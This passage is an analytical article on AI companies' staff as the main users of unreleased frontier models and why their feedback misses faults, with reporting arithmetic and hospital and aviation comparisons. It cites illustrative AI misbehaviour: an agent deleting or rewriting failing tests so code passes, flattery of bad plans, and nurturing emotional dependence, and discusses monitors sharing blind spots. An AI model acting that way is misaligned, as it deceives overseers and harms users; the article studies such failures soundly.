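# AI company staff as the main users of frontier models, and what their feedback misses

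## Background: models that staff use before, or instead of, the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each company's own staff are the first to do real work with a new one. Employees use it to write software, run experiments and prepare the training of its successor. Customers usually get it weeks or months later. Some models never reach customers, so everything the company learns about them from everyday use comes from its staff.

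### Internal deployment, agents and misbehaviour

People who study AI policy call this practice internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from the research organisation Apollo Research, define it as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment means making the system available to customers or the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also distinguish deployment from development. They count a system as deployed once it performs tasks and produces value inside the company, which excludes half-built tools. By that standard, an engineer deploys an unreleased model by having it repair a fault in the company's payment software, but not by testing it on exam questions. The distinction is less clear at an AI company, whose ordinary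 business is research on models, because a model that designs an experiment on another model is both an object of research and a working tool.

A staff user is an employee who uses the developer's models for work, whether or not those models have been released. Much of that work goes through agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent told to "find out why this program has become slow" opens files, runs the program, changes a few lines, runs it again and reports back, perhaps an hour later. The person who gave the instruction sees the report but may not open the log of the earlier steps.

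Misbehaviour is conduct by a model that its developer or user did not want and would object to if they understood it. Examples include an agent that rewrites a program's tests to make the program pass, and a chatbot that praises a ruinous business plan to please the user. The definition includes "if they understood it" because the user may be satisfied in both cases.

Anthropic uses a related concept, misalignment, which it defines as a property of a computation inside the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, from an August 2026 document in which the company made its case about how much danger its models pose. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic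 has written for its models. Honest mistakes don't count, and the computation need not be observable. Users see only the model's behavior, so staff feedback gives only indirect evidence of misalignment, and a user who catches an error often can't tell whether the agent made an honest mistake or took a shortcut.

### What changes when the users are employees

Staff and customers may use the same underlying model with quite different interfaces and safeguards. Kwon and Casper compare the two settings in detail. Customers are largely anonymous and use metered, logged interfaces that let them adjust little. Before release, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage rules. The company knows and has chosen its employees, so it accepts weaker safeguards for them in exchange for better performance. For research, developers often keep "helpful-only"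 versions built to comply with any request.

Internal systems have broader permissions than public ones. They may read the company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite the model's standing instructions. These permissions shape the tasks that staff give the systems. Kwon and Casper, and also Stix and colleagues, stress the automation of AI research itself.

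Each setting therefore hides certain faults from the people who work in it. Staff who work without a content filter will not notice when it wrongly turns away a nurse with a question about overdoses. Customers will not see an agent misuse its permission to launch training runs, because they cannot grant that permission. Staff feedback may also go out of date within days. Customers need a product that stays the same from month to month, so companies release models in fixed versions, but Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change more continuously, through repeated training on private data and new links to other tools.

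Stix and colleagues based their comparison largely on public statements by company leaders and on earlier papers, because outsiders had little other information. They concede a "significant information gap" about how companies deploy models internally. Anthropic has since disclosed much more about its own practice, which is the main reason so many of the following examples come from Anthropic. Their number doesn't imply that other companies use their models less.

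### Release in stages as a way of learning

Tests of a newly trained model cover only situations that somebody thought of, so developers can widen access in stages and fix the problems that users find at each stage. OpenAI did this publicly in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It released four versions of increasing size and power between February and November, so that it could watch for misuse of the weaker ones before releasing the strongest. With today's models, access usually goes first to a testing team, then to staff, then to selected customers, and finally to everyone.

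Wider use of a model reveals more of its faults, because rare misbehaviour is more likely to appear over many tasks. Suppose people give a model N tasks, and a share s of these can trigger a particular misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of those tasks, and users could notice it with probability v (its visibility), the expected number of sightings is N × s × p × v. For a hypothetical fault with p of one in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 suitable tasks has about a one in ten chance of producing it at least once. A million suitable tasks would produce it about a hundred times, and if users could notice half of those cases, they could report about fifty.

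More use helps only if s and v are both above zero. If the same fault arises only when a lonely person talks to the model for hours, even ten million coding tasks will not trigger it. Staged release gets around this because each new group brings different tasks and people. If the release stops at the staff, s stays at the level set by their own work.

Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview, part of the company's Claude family of models, for at least six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026, and they had encountered misbehaviour in that time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced the model as too powerful for public release. The public had already learned of it by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic wrote in its April risk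 report on the model that it was used heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and agent work, and was available to certain customers but not released generally.

### Model 2 and the models after it

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger, unreleased successor called Model 2, which staff were already using "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. The company wrote that it had no current plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 is the clearest public case of a frontier model whose only users are staff.

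Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Anthropic called it "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, its strongest model of the time, and a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. According to figures Mowshowitz takes from the report, Model 2 led by 1.5 points on a broad capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress. Its lead was larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that the company did not bother to give Model 2 general skills it would not need. If he is right, the model fits its users' work unusually well, and their satisfaction with it would be weak evidence of how it would treat anyone else.

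Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Mowshowitz lists other plausible motives, such as the danger of the model or a wish not to help competitors. The same risk report covered a Model 1, roughly on a par with the Mythos models, which the company did not expect to deploy widely even among its staff. Unreleased models are therefore not unusual, but Model 2 differs in that a whole company relies on it daily.

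The public also gets less information about such a model. Anthropic publishes a system card, its main safety document on a model, with each release, so an unreleased model doesn't get one. It expects to issue risk reports every three to six months. The August risk report described the situation as of 15 July, so readers learned of Model 2 a month late. Anthropic also said in the report that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected increases in capability. When tests can't distinguish between strong models, assessments have to rely more on the experience of people who use the models.

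Later disclosures also show unreleased models. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the company trains it further to be useful. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), highlighted three points at the end of his charts that represent unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart that also ended with an unreleased model from November.

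### How much of the work is internal

According to Anthropic's figures, staff use of its models is much more than a short trial before public release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In its August risk report, the company put the share at a "large majority" of the code merged into production and said that AI help had made internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents run at once on one internal platform.

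The company reported these figures about itself and used its own models to rate who leads what. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share of merged code doesn't measure how hard the code was to write. None of the figures measures the fraction of a model's total use that happens inside the company, which must be small for a popular released model but is 100% for Model 2.

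The 30,000 agents also matter because Anthropic's staff cannot read along with that many at once. Kwon and Casper describe some internal set-ups in which AI systems call on other AI systems with minimal human oversight, so that the immediate "user" of a model is another model. Internal use can therefore grow enormously while the amount that a person sees hardly grows, which means that N rises and v falls in the arithmetic above.

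### Why the gap may widen

The public model lags behind the internal one by the time that testing, safeguards and commercial planning take. The gap in ability is roughly that delay multiplied by the speed of progress, so if AI systems make AI research faster, the same delay leaves customers further behind.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published data on 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. They found that OpenAI's loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. With a three-month release delay, the gap in loss between the internal and public models would have been about 0.006 at the old rate and would be about 0.039 at the new one. The gap in usefulness would not necessarily be seven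 times larger. The data come from one company, which measured the loss on a sample of its own code, and Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. The data also do not establish that AI assistance caused the acceleration.

The delay can also grow. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would have reason to taper off external release. Skilled AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so a firm that automates their work first can pull further ahead, while releasing a model shows competitors what the firm has. Safety is now a second motive. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that employees of the two companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal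 use.

Two things work against a longer period of staff-only use. Companies earn money by selling access, and a model that only staff can use brings in revenue only indirectly. A company that slows training as well as release also delays the internal model. Anthropic has done some of this by moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a law that would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training or internal deployment. Regulators could block either, so a model would face outside scrutiny before staff used it. Without such a law, a company that becomes more cautious only about release will lengthen the period in which its staff are the only users.

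Staff are in several respects better placed than customers to give feedback on a model. Many of them know how the models work, they can often open the logs, and they can directly ask the colleagues who train the model. A customer who notices something odd has only a feedback button. But this knowledge and access help only if a misbehaviour comes up in the staff's own work, someone recognises it as misbehaviour, and that person takes the trouble to report it.

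## The steps from a misbehaviour to a correction

Five things must happen before user feedback leads a company to correct a fault in a model. The model must encounter a situation that triggers the fault, and misbehave. A sign of the misbehaviour must appear where the user can see it, and the user must recognise it as wrong and report it. Someone who can change the model or its safeguards must then act on the report. If any of the first four steps fails, the company gets no report and cannot tell from user feedback whether the model has a fault.

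Several things must happen before training can correct an agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. An engineer must give the agent a job with a failing test in it, and the agent must take the shortcut. The deletion must show up in the agent's summary or in the list of changed files, which the engineer may only skim. The engineer must then recognise the deletion as a shortcut, which a hurried reader would mistake for tidying. Even then, the engineer may simply restore the test and carry on, because that takes ten seconds, compared with ten minutes for a report. If the engineer does file a report, the team that trains the model must decide that the case is more than a one-off.

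### The formula

Multiplying the number of tasks by s, p and v gives the expected number of sightings. Two more factors turn sightings into reports:

expected reports = N × s × p × v × r × t

Here N is the number of sessions, where a session is one continuous piece of work with the model. The new factor r is the chance that a user who could see the misbehaviour recognises it as wrong, and t is the chance that a user who has recognised it tells the company.

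Each factor applies only to the cases that got through the earlier ones, so r is a share of visible failures, not all failures. If a is the chance that a report leads to a correction, the expected number of corrections is the expected number of reports times a.

None of the factors after N can exceed 1, which limits what a company gains by improving any one of them. If users can see half of all failures, perfect visibility would only double the reports. But the share of suitable sessions can be too small by a factor of several hundred, and improving the later steps cannot make up for that.

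### Two illustrative cases

The figures below are hypothetical. Both cases assume a million staff sessions with a model that misbehaves in one out of every 1,000 sessions where the fault could occur. One fault occurs in coding, and the other is encouraging emotional dependence, for instance by nudging a lonely person to confide in the model instead of in friends.

| Step | Coding fault | Emotional dependence |
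|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Triggering situation arises | 60%, leaving 600,000 | 0.1%, leaving 1,000 |
| Model misbehaves | 1 in 1,000, leaving 600 | 1 in 1,000, leaving 1 |
| User could see it | 1 in 2, leaving 300 | 1 in 10, leaving 0.1 |
| User recognises it as wrong | 1 in 2, leaving 150 | 1 in 2, leaving 0.05 |
| User reports it | 1 in 20, leaving 7.5 | 1 in 20, leaving 0.0025 |

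The company would almost certainly receive at least one report about the coding fault, since the expected number is 7.5. For emotional dependence, the chance of receiving any report is about one in 400, and staff would need about 400 million sessions before the company could expect one. The expected number of reports is 3,000 times higher for the coding fault. Visibility accounts for a factor of 5, and the share of suitable sessions accounts for the remaining factor of 600.

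If the company trained its staff to see, recognise and report every failure, the coding fault would produce 600 reports and emotional dependence would produce one, because only one such failure happens in the million sessions. How closely these figures match real staff use depends on what employees ask the models to do.

### What medicine has measured

Hospitals provide good measurements of the later steps, because outsiders can establish how many patients were harmed and then look for each case in the hospital's own reports. The inspector general's office of the US health department did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012). It started from 293 events in which medical care had harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had used it for 40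 of the 293 events (14%) and for only 2 of the 18 most serious ones.

The inspectors asked hospital administrators why so many events had gone unreported. The administrators judged that staff had not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. In the terms of the formula, staff recognised about 38% of the events as reportable and reported a little over a third of those. The division is rough because it rests on administrators' opinions after the fact, and because some of the 62% were failures of visibility, since in 5% of all events the symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

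The administrators' reasons suggest that hospital staff were looking for mistakes more than for harm. Staff tended to leave out events when nobody had made a perceptible error, when the harm was a known side effect, or when it happened often. They reported every fall, a common focus of hospital safety campaigns, but only one of 17 catheter-related events. Administrators worried that this pattern draws resources towards sudden harm, such as a fall, and away from harm that develops over time, such as a blood clot. When a model deletes a test, the harm happens at one moment, like a fall, whereas a user's emotional dependence on a model develops over time, like a clot.

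Even serious falls can go unreported. *Adverse Events*, the inspectors' overview of this work, lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

Many cases also drop out at the last step. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after 5. They did not investigate the other 12 because they took them for isolated incidents. In all, 293 cases of harm led to five changes, though not every report should have led to one, since some hospitals already had sensible precautions in place. If an AI company also acted on one report in eight, the 7.5 reports of the coding fault would lead to just under one correction on average.

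The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* in July 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not determine whether the rest had been captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. The share captured rose from 14% in the earlier study to about a third, but the later study also counted events that hospitals picked up through other surveillance, so the rise does not show that staff report more readily.

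Doctors and nurses report the harmful side effects of drugs even less often. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues, covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive searching with those reported to the official schemes. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

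The one-in-20 reporting rate in the table is close to that median, but the two are only loosely comparable. The 94% includes doctors who never connected the symptom with the drug, which the formula treats as a failure of r. Multiplied together, the table's r and t mean that 2.5% of visible failures are reported, against about 6% in the drug studies and 14% in the hospitals in 2008. Using the hospital figure would raise the number of reports from 7.5 to 42 for the coding fault and from 0.0025 to 0.014 for emotional dependence, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

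Reporting rates also vary widely between institutions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of about 4% of cases. At a single Australian centre, staff had filed reports on 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. One AI company's reporting rate therefore may not hold at another. A company can also influence its rate. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that tied under-reporting strongly to what health workers know and think about reporting.

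Anyone who wants to raise the number of reports needs to know which step is failing, and the hospital evidence on this is mixed. An earlier study by the US inspectors found that hospitals reported only 1% of harm events to state authorities, although about 12% met the states' reporting requirements. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* quotes the inspectors' view that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events, rather than withheld ones they knew about. In the newer *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspectors found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 events that were in their own systems and had to be reported to outside authorities. An AI company's risk report is a similar step from inside to outside, so the public may not learn of a fault even after staff have reported it and the company has logged it.

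Aviation has used voluntary reports for even longer. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of incidents, NASA removes their names, and the regulator waives some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional breaches. NASA still warns readers not to use the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

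### Why more of the same users may not help

The arithmetic so far is correct only if each session is an independent chance to catch the fault, and sessions are not independent when users tend to miss the same things for the same reason. If all the nurses on a ward regard catheter infections as normal, hiring more nurses who trained there will not produce more reports.

Nuclear plant engineers face a similar problem when they install backup copies of important equipment, because a single event could disable all the copies at once. They call this a common-cause failure. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) attributes it to a cause of failure and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, look for groups of components with a high potential to fail together, which usually have a similar mission, manufacturer,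 maintenance or environment. Staff users at one company may share an employer, a profession, a set of tools and a kind of task.

A shared blind spot is a failure that every member of a group tends to miss for the same reason. Let b be the chance that the whole group is blind to a particular fault, q the chance that one user notices it if the group is not blind, and n the number of users. Then

P(nobody notices) = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^n

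The formula adds the probabilities of two cases. The group is blind with probability b, and then nobody notices the fault, however many people the group contains. Otherwise, with probability 1 − b, each user independently misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)^n.

Suppose that 500 people use the model and each has a 0.01 chance (q) of noticing the fault. Without a shared blind spot, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.007. If there is a 0.2 chance (b) that the users share a blind spot, the chance that nobody notices rises to about 0.205. With 5,000 users it is still 0.2, and adding more similar users cannot lower it further. If the fault exists and the 500 have said nothing, the probability that a shared blind spot is the reason is about 97%, because the blind spot accounts for 0.2 of the 0.205.

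Adding users with different blind spots lowers the chance of missing a fault much more than adding users with the same ones. If a second group of 500 has the same b and q but a blind spot unrelated to the staff's, the chance that both groups miss the fault is 0.205 × 0.205, or about 0.04. In practice, the two blind spots won't be completely independent. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of the kind of control system used in nuclear plants, notes that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never removes them completely. A model that its developer never releases, such as Model 2, has no second group of users.

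The chain of steps determines q, the chance that an employee recognises a fault at least once. If 500 employees split the table's million sessions equally, each has 2,000 sessions and about a 26% chance of recognising the coding fault. Someone will notice it unless the whole group is blind to it. For emotional dependence, q is about 0.0001, and the chance that none of the 500 notices is about 95% even if b is zero. Staff would probably miss that fault because it is rare. Enough extra sessions could in principle fix this, but they would not fix a blind spot.

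Real blind spots are probably less absolute than b implies. The model in the 2014 study of control systems includes independent failures, shared causes that disable some elements, and shared causes that disable all of them. The blind spot formula leaves out shared causes that disable only some. If a common habit blinds 450 of 500 employees, the other 50 can still notice the fault, though with q at 0.01 they would all miss it about 60% of the time. With 5,000 employees and the same proportions, 500 can still notice it, and the chance that they all miss it falls below 1%. In that case more users help, and a large b would make staff feedback look worse than it is.

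It also matters which people remain alert. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) makes the point that two machines with the same number of broken parts can have very different remaining lives, depending on which parts broke. Likewise, fifty alert employees won't notice a fault if none of them does the kind of work in which it arises.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

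Both formulas multiply averages, which is accurate only when the quantities being averaged are nearly uncorrelated. Suppose half of the staff recognise and report every visible failure, while the other half recognise and report none. Then r and t each average one half, so the product predicts that a quarter of visible failures lead to a report, when in fact half do. The formulas can also overestimate reporting if the people who encounter a fault most often are the least inclined to object to it, as may happen with users who enjoy a model's flattery.

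Reporting may also depend on how many people have seen the same fault. The hospital administrators suspected that staff skipped some reports because they assumed a colleague would file one. If AI company staff do the same, each person becomes less likely to report a fault as it becomes better known, and a widely known fault may bring in no more reports than a rare one.

Whether anyone acts depends in turn on where the reports go. In the 2012 study, 11 of the 40 reports went to specialised departmental systems, and in most of those cases the hospital's central safety staff learned of the event only from a later summary. If eight reports of the coding fault went to eight different teams, each team could reasonably think it was an isolated incident.

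The largest omission is automated monitoring, in which software, often another model, reads records of use and flags suspect cases for people to review. Monitoring does not depend on the user, so a single detection rate replaces v, r and t. Airlines have an equivalent in flight data monitoring, where software checks recordings of ordinary flights and picks out, for example, an approach that was too fast, whether or not the crew mentioned it. Hospitals use similar methods. In the 2025 study, real-time patient monitoring flagged 40% of the captured events and reviews of medical records flagged 54%.

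In the illustrative coding case, a monitor that caught one failure in three would flag 200 of the 600 failures, compared with 7.5 user reports. Reviewers would still have to recognise these failures, and if the monitor also flagged one harmless session in 1,000, they would have to pick them out from about 1,000 false alarms. For emotional dependence, the same monitor would raise the expected number of detections from 0.0025 to about 0.33, which is still less than one because it can only check sessions that take place. It might do worse if it checked each session separately, since dependence can build up over many conversations that each look harmless.

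A monitor can also share the staff's blind spots. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies stack several safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese, so that each covers the holes in the others. This works to the extent that the holes are in different places. A monitor built on a model from the same family as the one it watches, or on a list of misbehaviours that the same staff wrote, brings back the coupling that common-cause analysts look for. Staff who had only seen the model write code would be unlikely to put emotional dependence on the list.

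## Who the staff users are and what they ask models to do

The most detailed public account of staff use is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025. That August, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its strongest models when it collected the data, so the study describes staff use well before Mythos Preview or Model 2.

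### Staff use at Anthropic

Of the people surveyed, 55% used Claude every day to find and fix errors in code, 42% to understand existing code, and 37% to build new features. Fewer used it daily for planning, data analysis or the visible parts of websites and apps. On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier.

The transcripts showed similar uses, and the mix changed quickly. Between February and August, work on new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of Claude Code use, and designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. The average number of messages a person sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2. Staff were giving the model harder software work and intervening less in each session.

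Teams used the models for different tasks within the same broad field. The team that pre-trains Claude spent 54.6% of its August sessions building new features, much of which meant running extra experiments. The security team spent 48.9% of its sessions understanding code. The safety researchers did more front-end work than most teams, often to chart their data.

The task figures reflect what staff trusted the model with as well as what they needed done. In the interviews, engineers said they delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept strategy and design decisions for themselves, although some had begun delegating harder tasks as their trust grew. More than half of the respondents thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

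Anthropic listed limits of the study. About half of the responses came from posts on internal chat channels, and the rest came from direct messages to 207 people in 20 teams, 31% of whom answered. Enthusiasts and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Respondents gave their names to their own employer, which may have made them kinder about its product. Their figures for the previous year relied on memory. The transcript sample shows only how the shares of tasks changed, so a task's share could fall even as its volume grew.

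Anthropic's study is good evidence of what its engineers do with Claude at work, but it could hardly have detected personal use. The *Claude at Work Survey* offered eleven kinds of task, from debugging to infrastructure, and one open question about anything else. An employee who had asked Claude about a rash could have mentioned it only in the open question, and Anthropic published no tally of those answers. The study's transcripts came from a coding tool.

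### Newer figures and staff outside engineering

Most figures published since then measure how much staff use the models, and fewer cover what they use them for. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. But high-level research planning made up only a minimal share of the work they handed off, according to OpenAI findings reported by Fortune (2026).

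Staff users include people outside engineering. At OpenAI, the company's coding agent, Codex, became the main AI tool in every department during 2026, with Legal, Finance and Recruiting reaching that point around April. OpenAI said Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens (fragments of text) its models generated for staff. The Next Web reported that the legal team generated 13 times more tokens in June 2026 than in November 2025, and noted that all the statistics came from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

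Lawyers and recruiters could widen the range of tasks considerably, since a recruiter can notice that a model is unfair to a job applicant, and a lawyer can notice that it has invented a precedent. But a wider range of professions does not guarantee a similarly wide range of tasks. OpenAI described its non-technical staff as regularly using Codex for coding, which is outside their job descriptions. At Anthropic in 2025, non-technical employees used Claude Code for debugging in 51.5% of their sessions, such as fixing network problems, and for data science in another 12.7%. These figures exclude the ordinary chat window, where an employee is more likely to draft a difficult email.

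### What the public asks for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the main study of public use. The economists sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A model sorted the messages into 24 categories, and no person read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year before. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, while practical guidance, writing and searching for information together made up more than three-quarters.

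OpenAI has since updated the data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage, excluding Codex and business accounts. OpenAI warns that the data probably understates business and technical use. The broad pattern has held in two other OpenAI reports. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the balance between work and other use followed its earlier trend. By August more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and *From asking to doing* (2026) listed the same three leading uses. Making and analysing images and other media grew fastest, to 7.8% of messages.

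Claude's customers are closer to Anthropic's staff in how they use models. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's report series on how people use Claude, covers ordinary chats and Cowork, the company's agent for general office tasks. Personal matters made up about 35% of these conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for less help with slide decks and marketing copy and more with emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. About a sixth of the conversations produced code or other technical work.

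The table puts these figures beside those from Anthropic's staff.

| Kind of use | Anthropic staff, Claude Code sessions, August 2025 | Consumer ChatGPT messages, Chatterji and colleagues | Public Claude chats and Cowork, 2026, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and technical work | Nearly everything, since the data come from a coding tool | 4.2% (programming only) | About a sixth |
| New software features | 36.9% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
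| Code design or planning | 9.9% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Writing | No figure | 24% | About a third |
| Practical guidance | No figure | 29% | 11% |
| Information and explanations | No figure | 24% | 17% (explanations only) |
| Tutoring or teaching | No figure | 10.2% | No comparable figure |
| Relationships and personal reflection | No figure | 1.9% | No comparable figure |
| Games and role play | No figure | 0.4% | No comparable figure |
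| Outside work | No figure | 73%, including schoolwork | 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends, without schoolwork |

The columns are only roughly comparable. OpenAI counted messages by what the user wanted, while Anthropic counted public conversations by what Claude produced. Some rows overlap because tutoring is part of practical guidance, and one staff session could count under several tasks. The ChatGPT figures for writing, guidance and information describe mid-2025, whereas those for the narrower topics cover a whole year. These differences could not plausibly explain the gap between 4.2% and nearly all.

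A count of all use of OpenAI's models would put the programming share higher than 4.2%, because programmers had begun to work outside ChatGPT. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT use in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that people had moved this work to coding agents and to their own software, connected directly to the models.

Even after release, people use different models for different things. In the Economic Index data, Opus, the most capable of the models compared, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chats and Cowork conversations. A developer that releases its strongest model to everyone may therefore still learn mostly how it behaves with programmers.

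### What is nearly absent from staff use

Several common or sensitive uses have no counterpart in the staff figures. Health is the most widespread. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title as the OpenAI paper, examined use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal conversations made up 55.0% to 63.7% of the total, and health and wellness was the most common personal topic in all four countries. Other prominent topics varied by country, including religious questions and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, creative writing and current affairs in Nigeria, and self-reflection in Brazil.

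Conversations on these subjects also run longer. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), those about health, fitness and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, the joint highest of any topic. Those about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96, and those about data analysis averaged 1.39. A fault that builds up slowly, such as a model's growing agreement with a user's mistaken belief about an illness, has more time to develop in longer conversations.

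Researchers disagree about how common companionship is. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were about games and role play. Zao-Sanders estimated that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI, a difference Chatterji and colleagues attribute to his collecting examples by hand from online posts. Companionship is hard to measure partly because the subject of a message doesn't show how the user regards the model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations by the role users gave the system. When users treated it as a companion, 43.3% of the conversation was role play and 24.3% concerned mental health. When they treated it as an adviser, health was the most common subject at 20.8%, followed by finance at 15.7%.

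ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even the low estimate of 1.9% means about 340 million messages a week about relationships. The earlier worked example assumed that one staff session in 1,000 could trigger emotional dependence. The public share of messages about relationships is 19 times higher, though only some of those messages would create the risk. No developer has published the share of staff messages that are about relationships.

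Children are missing from both sides of the comparison. AI companies employ adults, and OpenAI excludes users who give their age as under 18 from its usage research to protect their privacy. Chatterji and colleagues found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages, so people just under 18 are probably heavy users too. But the best public statistics don't cover what they ask, so they are no help in judging how much staff miss about how minors use models.

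These studies also don't measure how well users read. The Economic Index comes closest, by estimating how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Prompts that led to recipes or guidance needed fewer than ten years, while those that led to academic papers needed more than 16. In almost every category, Claude's reply was harder to read than the prompt, by about a year on average. Some of this gap exists because educated people also type short, careless prompts. Still, software engineers would seldom notice that a reply is slightly too difficult for other users, since they can read it without effort.

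OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained share fastest since 2023. Models are more likely to make errors in languages with little digital text to train on, which researchers call low-resource. An engineer who can't read Burmese cannot tell whether a reply in it is wrong or insulting.

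Staff fall ill, get lonely and have children, and some grew up speaking Urdu or Burmese. They may well consult a chatbot about all of this in the evening, on a personal account with a released model, but no developer has published figures on it. Personal use of an unreleased model is harder, because an employee who wanted to ask Model 2 about a divorce would presumably have to do it on a company system.

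### How alike the staff are

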